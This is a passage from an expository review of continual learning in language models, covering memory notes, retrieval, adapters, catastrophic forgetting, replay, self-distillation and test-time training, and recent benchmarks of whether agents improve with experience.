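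If the conversation outgrows the context window, the harness can have the model write a summary and continue from it. This takes little compute, but the model has to predict what will matter later, and it may drop the rule about stars because the rule looks trivial beside a week of results. If each summary has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the rule, the rule has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten summaries.

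The model can also write the rule in a notes file, which the harness adds to the context window at the start of every session. According to Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), most chat platforms now keep some notes of this kind. A person can read and correct the file, and it will still work when the laboratory switches to a newer model. But every note takes up room in the context window, whether or not it is relevant. With 500 notes of 30 tokens each, the model has to process 15,000 tokens before it gets to the day's question.

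A note can also be wrong or out of date, and a model may not act on a correct one. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often struggled to follow written reflections on their own failures, whether or not the reflections would have helped. The agent tested was a small model, and larger ones may follow reflections more reliably.

When there are too many notes to load at once, a memory system can store them separately and search for the few that best fit each request. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) describes MidBrain, a commercial system that adds a short set of consolidated notes to most requests and searches a longer record of past episodes for anything else that might help. The record can grow without filling the context window, because the system loads only the parts that the search returns.

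The search can easily miss the right note, though. A request to plot Tuesday's readings has nothing obvious in common with a note about stars, so the search may return advice on plotting instead. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) removed this problem by giving a model the right article for every question about recent events. The model got all the details right in 91 per cent of its answers. A real search would do no better on the same questions, and probably worse.

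People disagree about whether any of this counts as learning. In a LessWrong discussion, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one participant suggests that a model could leave itself notes about where to look for a bug, and another replies that this isn't "real" continual learning.

### Writing it into the weights

A developer, or a laboratory with a model it can modify, could instead fine-tune the model on the rule. The model would then not have to look the rule up, because the changed weights would affect its response to a star wherever one appears.

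Fine-tuning doesn't have to touch the original weights. A common shortcut is to train a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted table is

$$W'=W+BA.$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many. A company could keep a separate adapter for each laboratory, although an adapter made for one model generally won't work with the next.

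People can't correct the rule by editing a line in the weights, as they could in a notes file. The model may also start to interpret stars in everyone else's papers the way the group does. A model that keeps changing is harder to test, too. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume that the model stays the same. Researchers have worked longest on the risk that learning the rule will damage something the model already knew.

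### Why a new lesson can erase an old one

Catastrophic forgetting can happen in a model with only two weights. One such model takes inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at 1. Task A is to output 2 when the inputs are $(1,1)$, which the model already does.

Task B is to answer 3 when the inputs are $(1,0)$. The model answers 1, so training has to raise its answer by 2. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input. The second input is 0, so only $w_1$ changes, from 1 to 3. The model now gets task B right, but its answer to task A has become $3+1=4$.

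The model had enough capacity for both tasks, so the problem comes from training on them one after the other. With weights of 3 and −1, it would output $3-1=2$ on task A and 3 on task B. Training on task B alone can't find this solution, because $w_2$ has no effect on task B and the training data no longer includes task A.

Periodic retraining on task A solves the problem. Suppose training alternates between the tasks and each time changes the weights just enough to get that task right. From weights of 3 and 1, a step on task A lowers both by 1, to 2 and 0, and a step on task B raises the first back to 3. The answer to task A is now 3 instead of 4. After the next two rounds it is 2.5 and then 2.25, and the weights approach 3 and −1, which solve both tasks.

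A third task could still exceed the model's capacity. If the model also had to output 5 for the input $(0,1)$, $w_2$ would have to be 5, and no pair of weights would fit all three tasks.

### Rehearsing the old, or leaving it alone

Mixing old material into new training is called replay. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely used defence against forgetting. Replay normally requires the old data, which developers often don't release, but a language model can generate a substitute.

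Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model lost its ability to do the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When they repeated the experiment with replay, the model no longer forgot anything. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model, had it generate examples of the earlier tasks, and added these to the training data.

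They got nearly as good a result when they taught a hardware design language to a model with a billion weights, provided that the training penalised any change in the model's predictions on the replayed text. Ordinary training on text from another model's training data made the forgetting worse. They also confirmed that capacity can run out. A very small model that had already trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while one trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without that loss.

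Of the remedies here, only replay has evidence of use on a large model. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super was trained further on a mixture of its original training data and text the model had generated. Replay can also improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it improved web navigation by 4.5 per cent and answers to questions in Basque by 2 per cent in models with eight billion weights.

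Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that the amount to rehearse keeps growing. If a model learned one lesson on each of 250 working days and replayed every earlier lesson once a day, it would perform 31,125 replays in a year. Replaying a random sample takes less compute, but the sample probably wouldn't include a rule about stars that one laboratory mentioned in March.

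Lin and colleagues try to avoid the damage in the first place. In the two-weight model, this would mean adding a third weight that only task B uses. Raising that weight from 0 to 2 would correct the answer to task B and leave task A alone. Their language model has a layer with a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a small number. Before each update, they give slot $i$ the score

$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{1001}{n_i+1},$$

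where $c_i$ is how often the new material uses the slot and $n_i$ is how many of 1,000 batches of general text use it. A slot that all 1,000 batches use, perhaps for grammar, scores 0, because $\log 1=0$. For a slot that only nine of them use, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the main experiment with single facts.

After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for a model trained with an adapter and 89 per cent for one in which all the weights could change. The model had only 1.3 billion weights, and it needed the memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that have already been trained, and also reports little forgetting.

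Trivia is a limited test because a model with a searchable memory can already look up facts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say their longer-term aim is to help with tasks such as coding and reasoning, where it is hard to know which past experience to search for.

### Turning text into training

A model can usually follow the star rule while the rule is in its context window. Self-distillation uses this ability to train the model to follow the rule without having it in context. Shenfeld and colleagues use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a question and a worked example, while the student is given only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its predictions at each token towards the teacher's.

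This does less damage than copying an expert's answers, because the teacher is the same model and phrases answers in much the same way. The student also trains on its own answers, including its mistakes, instead of on sentences it would never have written.

In one experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model with seven billion weights about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. They asked it indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid, that required knowledge of a particular disaster but didn't mention it.

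| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

The same method, self-distillation, taught a model three skills one after another (answering science questions, using software tools and medical reasoning) without losing the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost each skill when it moved on to the next. Some of the model's older abilities still declined a little under self-distillation, which also took about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with three billion weights, but beat it by four points at seven billion and by seven points at 14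 billion. This is promising for larger models, which learn better from context and so make better teachers.

A model may learn little from simply training on a text, as the nine per cent in the table shows. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) compares models with students, who often rewrite a lecture in their own words before an exam. The paper's model reads a passage, writes out its implications, and trains on what it has written. Reinforcement learning then rewards the rewrites that lead to better answers.

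The model, which also had seven billion weights, answered 32.7 per cent of questions about a passage correctly without having seen the passage. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5 per cent. Training on the model's own rewrites of the passage raised it to 39.7 per cent, or 47.0 per cent after reinforcement learning, which was slightly better than with rewrites by the much stronger GPT-4.1. To rewrite the star rule, the model might write that a starred reading is too high, an unstarred one is ready to plot, and nobody should average the two.

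But when Zweiger and colleagues gave the model one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. During the reinforcement learning, each set of rewrites took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, and somebody had to supply questions with known answers, which laboratories seldom have for their own customs.

### Changing the weights while reading

Test-time training updates a model's weights as it reads. Tandon and colleagues built a model that can attend only to the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step on what it has just read, changing some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. It can retain information from before those 8,000 tokens only in these weights. The initial training prepares the model for this by scoring its predictions after such updates.

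With three billion weights and a text of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted the next token slightly better than one with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it found the hidden passkey only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the full-attention model. Its success rate roughly matched the share of the text covered by its 8,000-token window, which was about 6 per cent at that length. At 16,000 tokens, where the window covers half the text, the model found the passkey 46 per cent of the time, and at 32,000, where it covers a quarter, 24 per cent. So the model apparently found the passkey only when it was still in the window. The weight updates helped the model follow the text but did almost nothing for exact details, such as whether a star means corrected or uncorrected. The model also returns to its original weights for each new document, so nothing carries over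 to the next day.

Another approach trains a second network to write the weight updates. Doc-to-LoRA's network turns a document into an adapter containing these updates in less than a second. Charakorn and colleagues tested it mainly on a model with two billion weights. On a standard reading test, the adapted model scored 82.5 per cent as high without the passages in its context window as the model did with them. In a 128,000-token test, the adapter needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory, compared with over 12 gigabytes without it.

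Derehag found that, among questions the model could answer when given the passage, 46 per cent of the adapted model's wrong answers were correct answers to another question about the same passage. The adapted model had retained the contents but apparently linked facts to the wrong questions. A model with this fault might retain the fact that stars have to do with background light and still apply the correction to the wrong readings.

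Accuracy collapsed when Derehag combined the adapters of several documents, because each adapter affects every request, even those unrelated to its document. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Latent Merger* that storing a separate adapter for every document can become unsustainable. Derehag got a better result by turning all of a user's consolidated notes into a single adapter and leaving the retrieved episodes as text. On questions about users' preferences, this was about as accurate as keeping everything as text (39.1 and 39.0 per cent, respectively), but it saved few tokens.

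The *vSFT* experiments are more encouraging. After an agent fails, a supervising model writes feedback, and a network turns the feedback into an adapter for the next attempt. On a simulated shopping site, an agent with four billion weights beat a method that keeps the feedback in the context window by 18.2 per cent in success rate. Some of this advantage may come from the network's earlier training on successful attempts at such tasks. The method also still relies on a notes file, because the feedback is stored as text and the network makes a new adapter from the most recent entries each time.

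Apart from replay, these methods have been shown only on small models: 14 billion weights at most for self-distillation, seven billion for self-adapting models, and three billion or fewer for test-time training and the original sparse memory method. The leading laboratories may have tried them on much larger models without publishing the results.

### Was forgetting the wrong problem?

In May 2026, Lampinen argued that continual learning research had focused on what looks in retrospect like the wrong problem. For decades, researchers trained small networks on long series of tasks and tried to stop them from forgetting earlier ones. But developers now train large language models in several different stages, which he says wouldn't work at all if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

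He gives several reasons why it does. Larger networks forget less, partly because different tasks tend to change different weights. The two-weight model shows why this matters. If $e$ is the correction that task B requires, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the inputs for the two tasks, then training on task B changes the answer to task A by

$$e\,\frac{x_A\cdot x_B}{x_B\cdot x_B}.$$

Here that is $2\times 1/1=2$. If the two sets of inputs didn't overlap, the change would be zero. Two random directions typically overlap by about 10 per cent in a space of 100 dimensions and by 1 per cent in one of 10,000, so a larger network has more room to keep tasks apart. But real tasks aren't random, and the group's use of the star overlaps with the usual one however large the network is.

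Lampinen adds that models forget less after broad pretraining, and that knowledge that seems lost often remains in a network's inner layers. Retraining the output layer can then recover it fairly easily. Fairly standard techniques also help with the opposite problem, in which old learning makes a network worse at learning new things.

The evidence on how model size affects forgetting is mixed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites a 2023 study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from one billion to seven billion weights. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces much forgetting to the output layer, where the weights for words that the new data never uses drift from their old values. Correcting those weights afterwards recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss, so recovery may not always be easy. However, a small change to the training procedure prevented between 39 and 68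 per cent of the loss in models with up to 12 billion weights. Lampinen is therefore probably right that forgetting is manageable, but developers still have to take steps to limit it.

He thinks cumulative learning is the remaining gap. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may also improve her understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as one might expect. They often learn a new task well within one context window, but there is no general method for retaining what they learned beyond it.

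Lampinen sees two ways forward. The first is that existing techniques may be enough if a system writes notes, retrieves them when needed, and later distils them into its weights. This resembles an influential theory of human memory, in which the hippocampus stores an experience quickly and the cortex learns it gradually, mixed with other experiences. The main obstacle would then be practical, because updating weights often or separately for each user is expensive, though it should become cheaper as smaller models get better.

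The other possibility is that the sharp division between context and weights is the problem. In animals, changes in the connections between nerve cells can last from milliseconds to a lifetime, and different kinds of memory work over overlapping periods. A language model has only its context for the present conversation and its weights for everything before it. Lampinen doesn't claim to know which possibility is right. He also points out that a model may not need continual learning to reach a particular goal, such as a new result in mathematics.

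### What a student keeps after a year

After a year in the laboratory, a student has forgotten many facts, such as what the detector read on a particular day, and has to look them up. A model with a well-kept notes file and a good search tool does this at least as well, and it can look through a year of notebooks far faster.

Skills are harder to write down. The student can now run the group's analysis without the manual and notices when a step takes longer than it should. A model can follow the manual every time, which may be good enough if the manual is complete. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model three skills in succession, which suggests that models could also learn skills through updates to their weights, but somebody had to collect demonstrations for each skill.

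By now the student checks for stars out of habit, even when she is tired and nobody has mentioned them. A model with the rule in its notes may still overlook it, much as Schwartz's standing instructions helped Claude only a little. Training can create habits, including unwanted ones. Some models in the self-distillation experiments began their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when there was no text, because their teacher models had been given one.

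The most valuable thing the student has gained is probably a sense of what tends to work. Tandon and colleagues similarly point out that people forget a lecturer's first word but may use the intuition from the lecture years later. A notes file can record that a filter failed in March, but it is much harder to recognise in November that a new idea, described in quite different words, is likely to fail for the same reason.

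Fine-tuning can give a model some of this sense, as it did for the forecaster trained on 6,000 pairs of methods. But a student gets some of it from the few ideas she has time to try in a year. The experiments with weight updates mostly used facts, short tasks and questions with known answers, and none of them tested whether a model could learn as much from so few research projects.

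## Do agents get better at a job with experience?

A new research assistant is usually slow in the first month and much more useful by the sixth. Four benchmarks published between June and November 2026 give agents series of related tasks to test whether they improve in a similar way. The models' weights stayed fixed in all the published results, so the agents could keep what they learned only as text, code or other files.

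### Telling improvement from ability

An agent that solves nine tasks out of ten may have been that good when it started, so its score doesn't show that it learned from them. A rising score doesn't prove learning either, because the later tasks may be easier.

The remedy is to run the same agent on the same tasks twice. In the stateful run it keeps its experience of earlier tasks, and in the stateless run it starts afresh each time. A hard task is hard in both runs, so the difference between the scores shows what the experience was worth. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call this difference the gain. Because their tasks use different scoring scales, they divide it by the most that the agent could have gained:

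$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{stateful}}-\bar r_{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{stateless}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score in each kind of run and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. If an agent averages 0.40 when it starts afresh and 0.55 when it keeps its experience, and the maximum is 1.00, the normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25 per cent of the gap between its fresh-start average and the maximum.

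An agent can gain a lot from experience and still do poor work. At estimating patients' survival, an agent that combined Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of 12 systems but the lowest score. Its gain was large because it did even worse without its notes. Gains can also be negative. At poker, the same agent won 317 big blinds (the forced bet that opens a hand) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept notes.

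### Six jobs with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues chose six jobs, with 301 tasks in all, intended to have hidden regularities that no model could know from its training. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help. The agents fix bugs in two software projects, map which radio channels are in use, estimate survival from studies of an invented disease, answer questions about a database, play poker against opponents with fixed habits, and forecast a furniture shop's sales.

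The database job tests whether an agent can learn unwritten rules, like a laboratory's private rule about starred readings. The agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews, using a database with abbreviated column names and no guide. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent may run up to 15 trial queries before each answer. A correct answer scores 1, minus a fifteenth of a point for each trial query, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that works out early on that electronics prices are in cents shouldn't have to work it out again for later questions.

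After question 20, the database changes. Electronics products get a second price column with updated prices, but the old column stays. A new table replaces one of the old ones, which remains under another name with some of its rows missing. An agent that relies on its notes can therefore write a query that runs without an error but returns an out-of-date price.

The best system on this job was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, running Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 0.55 with its experience and 0.21 without, a normalised gain of 44 per cent. Across all six jobs, the best overall gain was only 25.4 per cent, achieved by Sonnet 4.6 with simply the whole history of the job in its context window.

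### Plain context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested five ways of carrying experience forward, all with GPT-5.4. Each score in the table is the share of the gap that a system closed between a fresh GPT-5.4 and the maximum.

| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Normalised gain | Score | Cost of all six jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant notes | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.30 |
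| Whole history in the context window | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex, a harness that condenses long conversations | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after every task | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits itself | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. The scores support this, and so do most of the gains, although Mem0 tied with plain context there. The jobs also suit plain context because they are only 12 to 120 tasks long, whereas a record of a year's work in a laboratory would not fit in the context window.

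In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems, with slightly different figures. The top gain was 24.1 per cent, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better with Mem0 than with plain context. The newest model listed was Claude Opus 4.7, from April, so the benchmark can't yet show whether this autumn's models learn any better.

The top system's learning was clearest in the sales and radio jobs. The radio job requires good records more than insight, because transmitters can fall silent for long periods and an agent does well if it keeps listing those it heard earlier. In bug-fixing, which is closer to a PhD student's work, four of the 12 systems did worse with experience than without it.

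Asawa and colleagues say that agents commonly clung to early wrong beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. They don't report how often this happened, and in one of their detailed examples the agent made the opposite mistake and changed its forecast too readily. After scoring 0.945, this agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year for five years. When its next score was 0.936, it predicted growth of 16 per cent a year instead, reaching 580. A human forecaster would probably want more than one year's result before changing a five-year trend.

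In another example, the agent had learned the right information from earlier clinical studies but didn't use it. The fifteenth study left out several measurements that the earlier ones had included. The agent decided that the 28 patient groups concerned didn't apply to the new study and gave them all the same survival estimates.

### Five research projects in an afternoon

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test so far to a research career. Each task is a small machine learning research project. The agent gets data and 30 minutes to write code, train and compare predictive models, and submit as many solutions as it likes. It then picks one as final, without seeing how any of them score on the hidden test data.

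There are nine families of three to five related projects. In one family, the agent forecasts traffic on four road networks. In another, it looks for equations that become simple after the right change of variables. A stateful agent keeps its conversation, code and results from one project to the next. The first project in each family doesn't count, which leaves 32 projects for each agent.

Besides final scores, Qin and colleagues measured how quickly the agents found good solutions. If $r_j$ is the score of a solution submitted at time $t_j$ and $B$ is the time allowed, the search score is

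$$U=\frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \max_{t_j\le t} r_j\,dt,$$

the best score so far, averaged over the whole project. An agent whose only solution is worth 80 points gets a search score of 64 if it submits after six minutes and 40 if it submits after 15.

| Agent | Gain in search score | Minutes to first valid solution, with and without experience | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | 9.5 / 18.7 | +0.4 |
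| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | 7.7 / 16.3 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | 7.7 / 11.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | 6.1 / 8.5 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | 8.4 / 9.2 | +0.2 |

Experience helped all five agents find good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, the experienced agents' best solutions were ahead by 24.0 points on average. The lead fell to 15.7 points at the halfway mark, 6.5 at three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline.

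Much of the experienced agents' early lead came from submitting a valid solution sooner, because an agent scores zero until it has one. After that point, they improved their work no faster than the fresh agents. Only Sonnet 4.6's final scores rose noticeably, and most of its 7.6-point gain came from two of the nine families. Its average gain in the other seven was about one point.

Nearly all these results come from one pair of runs per family. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its gain in search score varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the gain itself. The large gains of Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are therefore much more convincing than the other three.

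The agents often simply reused code. On one electricity-forecasting task, Sonnet 4.6 recognised the structure from the previous task, ran the same programs on the new data and adjusted how it combined them. Its first solution was better than the final solution of a copy without that experience. Students also reuse code, and that is a good reason to be faster on a second project.

A lesson from one project may have hurt Opus 5's work on a later one. It began the first project by training five models before it had saved a usable solution, and it had nothing to submit at the deadline. It then wrote itself a rule to save a valid solution within about three minutes. On the later project it followed the rule, but it trained on only part of the data and submitted just two solutions, scoring 0.978 out of 1. A fresh copy submitted eight and scored 0.998. The computer was also busy with other work,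 so the rule may not explain all of the difference.

More experience didn't reliably help more. Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same weather-forecasting task after two, four or six earlier tasks. Its first solution improved by 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points, but its final solution was never better than a fresh copy's, and after six tasks it was far slower to find good solutions. Each figure comes from a single run.

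Experience may add little to the final score on these projects because thirty minutes gives a fresh agent time to catch up. When Qin and colleagues varied the limit from 15 minutes to an hour in one family of projects, the gain in final score shrank as the limit grew. A head start would probably matter more on a project too long to finish in the time available.

### Notes from the wrong project

An experienced agent might do better because it has learned something about the problem, or merely because it has working code and knows how to submit a solution. To separate these explanations, Qin and colleagues had four of the agents start every task in the energy-forecasting family from scratch, with nothing carried over except "insight cards". Agents had used these cards to record what they found in earlier experiments, how sure they were, what they recommended and when the advice might fail.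 Some runs got cards from the same family, some got cards from an unrelated family, and some got none.

Which cards the agents got hardly affected their final scores. Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.7 points higher with the relevant cards than with none, and 14.9 points higher with the unrelated ones. GPT-5.4 gained 5.0 points with the relevant cards and 4.8 with the unrelated ones. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well with relevant cards and with none.

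The unrelated cards may still have contained useful general advice, since at least some came from other forecasting work, such as predicting exchange rates. The test also had only four scored tasks, too few to rule out a modest benefit from relevance. Relevant cards did improve the first solutions of three of the four agents, by 2.6 to 5.9 points.

Relevant notes could also narrow an agent's search. On one task, Sonnet 4.6 had 21 relevant cards, which named the kind of model that had worked best before. It used that kind and had a valid solution after nine minutes, with an error of 0.588. With 21 unrelated cards, it took 21 minutes but tried more approaches and reached a lower error of 0.543. With no cards, its error was 0.538.

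An agent in the Codex harness used its notes better on a solar-power task. The notes recommended modelling a daily cycle plus a correction. The agent kept that idea, but it checked the cycle length in the notes against the new data, found that the length was wrong and replaced it. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 on the same task with unrelated notes. By the end the errors were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.48.

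### Assignments that build on one another

In *Continual AutoResearch*, no project depends on another's results, whereas projects in a thesis usually do. For *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026), more than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each, drawn from their own work. An agent must pass each assignment in a series to reach the next, and it keeps its memory as it goes through all 120 series in a fixed order.

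In one series of assignments, the agent works for a team whose chips use an old version of a processor design. It first lists which later bug fixes are relevant to the team's chips. It then measures how far one bug distorts a counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the patched design for security, and finally writes the notice telling customers about the faults. A fix missed in the first assignment can cause problems in all the later ones.

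The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2 per cent of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each. It passed 47.7 per cent when it got a second attempt after a failure, along with feedback on the general area of the problem. Even then, it completed only 28 of the 120 series.

One failure ends a series, so a low completion rate doesn't show that the agent got worse as it went on. With feedback, Opus 5 passed 86 per cent of the first assignments. Of the later assignments it reached, it passed 66 per cent of the second, 69 per cent of the third, 85 per cent of the fourth and 70 per cent of the fifth. These figures don't show improvement either, because the series it got furthest in were probably the ones that suited it best.

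The exam has no stateless run, so we can't tell how much of the success came from experience. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this would take a separate comparison. The gain from feedback is also hard to interpret, because the agents got an extra attempt along with the feedback. Scoring adds some noise. The grader, a language model, agreed with people on 96.9 per cent of individual requirements, but an assignment has 27 requirements on average and missing one is enough to fail, so even occasional grading errors can change whether an assignment passes.

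The harness made a large difference. Six models each ran in two open harnesses. With feedback, they passed an average of 28.2 per cent of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8 per cent in OpenClaw. Better memory may be one reason, but the harnesses differ in other ways too.

### Learning from a method and learning from an answer

A student who has seen one worked example can often solve the next problem, and a good student can sometimes work out the method from the answer alone. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both abilities with 50 computing problems. The model first tried an example, then received either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code. It then had to do the same computation on new input.

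| Model | Correct after answer, explanation and code | Correct after answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 94% | 6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64% | 32% |

Models given the code mainly had to adapt it, so the first column shows little about whether they understood the method. The answer alone helped some models. On the 23 problems that GPT-5.4 answered under every condition, it was right 57 per cent of the time with no example, 74 per cent with the answer alone and 96 per cent with the full explanation.

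The difference matters because researchers are seldom given the method. When an experiment fails, the researcher learns that the idea didn't work and has to find out why. These models learned well from a teacher who explained everything. An adviser can do that for established techniques, but not for the part of a thesis that nobody has worked out yet.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether models carry a way of asking questions from one puzzle to another. In each puzzle, the model gets part of a strange story and may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find the hidden explanation. In one story, the explanation depends on somebody mistaking an object in a river for waterweed. A model that has seen this solution might learn to ask early in a new puzzle whether the most prominent object is really what it seems.

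Five models worked on new stories with no previous cases, and again after six solved ones. Qwen 3.6 Plus improved from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100 (the interval for the gain was 7.4 to 20.0). The other four changed by between −3.8 and +5.9 points, and all their intervals included zero. With only seven stories, the test could easily miss a modest improvement. Qwen did much better with help on the current story, scoring about 86 points when it could first read a full set of example questions and answers.

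In the last part of the benchmark, models run a simulated vending business for a year. GPT-5.4 earned $5.69 a day in the first three months and $7.67 in the last three, while Kimi K2.6 fell from $5.89 to $2.86 as it restocked less and waited more. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro kept buying products that didn't fit the machine. It eventually found a workable way to stock the machine in three of its five runs and went bankrupt in the other two. These changes are only weak evidence about learning, because there is no stateless run for comparison, each decision draws on summaries of at most eight recent steps, and a business can earn more simply because it has built up stock and cash.

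### A test that a student could take

All four benchmarks are short compared with a doctorate. The longest series in *Continual AutoResearch* takes two and a half hours, and all of *Continual Learning Exam* took Opus 5 about 59 hours. Longer tests would be expensive, since one pass through AhaBench already costs about $50,000. No agent in these results changed its weights, although Asawa et al. and Cheng et al. would both allow this.

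Human learning curves on the same tasks are rare. Asawa et al., Qin et al. and Zhao et al. compare agents only with other agents or with fresh copies of the same agents. Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some of the jobs in *Continual Learning Bench*. To be useful here, the baselines would have to show how people's scores change from the first task to the last, because a single average doesn't show whether people or agents improve.

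Students, unlike agents, can't be reset, so a study comparing the two should vary the order of the work. For example, 24 students could each do 12 related projects, one a week, in one of 12 different orders. Each project would come first for two students and last for two others. If students do better on a project when it comes late, they have learned something from the others. Agents could follow the same 12 orders, with stateless runs as an additional check.

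A second group of students would need to spend the first weeks on unrelated projects, like the agents with the wrong cards. Without this group, we couldn't tell whether students had learned this laboratory's work or just got used to research in general. At the $20 an hour that Si and colleagues paid, 12 weeks of full-time work would cost $9,600 a student, or about $230,000 for each group of 24.

The projects should use unpublished data and depend on facts that a newcomer could discover only by working on them, such as a detector's drift in the afternoons. One of those facts should change halfway through, as in the database job. Something learned in the first week should be needed again in the last, to test whether the students and agents remember it. Each student and agent would get half an hour with an adviser every week, and experts would grade the finished work without knowing who had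 done it. The agents could use any memory system, or train overnight on that day's work.

The results should include the starting score as well as the gain. If a model scores 60 on its first project and improves by one point each time, while a student starts at 40 and improves by five, the student catches up on the sixth project and is 24 points ahead by the twelfth. A test that stopped after five projects would show the model ahead throughout.

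## Is the learning gap built into how language models are made?

Agents that keep their experience as text usually gain little from it beyond a quicker start. This weakness may disappear as models improve, or it may result from how developers build them. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thinks it results from the design, and argued in a 2026 LessWrong post that "you can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn". In their replies, readers tested nearly every step of his argument.

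### A million steps and a hundred layers

Imitation learning trains a program to do what another agent does. Pretraining is a form of it, since a model learns to continue text as the people who wrote it did. Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict another program's moves as that program learns the video game Breakout. The other program starts by playing at random and improves over a million rounds of training. The transformer then plays on with its weights frozen. The other program might keep improving over the next ten million moves and find strategies the transformer never saw, but Byrnes doesn't expect the transformer to do so.

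His argument has roughly five premises:

1. The learning that matters builds new concepts on top of other new concepts, and it can continue for years.
2. A model with frozen weights can do this only through what it computes as it reads, and each pass through the network has a fixed number of layers.
3. People and models can understand some concepts only in sequence, and a new field has more of these steps than a network has layers.
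4. Written notes don't remove the limit, because the same weights have to make sense of the notes.
5. The only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to run them, changing the weights each time.

If all five are true, a model with frozen weights can't learn a new field in any depth, however long its context window.

Byrnes uses the example of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and of grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose a developer removes from the training data everything that mentions linear algebra or depends on it, trains a model on the rest, and puts several textbooks on the subject in the model's context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't develop the subject further or answer tricky questions that go beyond the textbooks. Almost every sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept to another. A person would need weeks or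 months to learn the subject, but her brain would change as she read, whereas the model's weights would stay fixed. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment.

### Do the premises hold?

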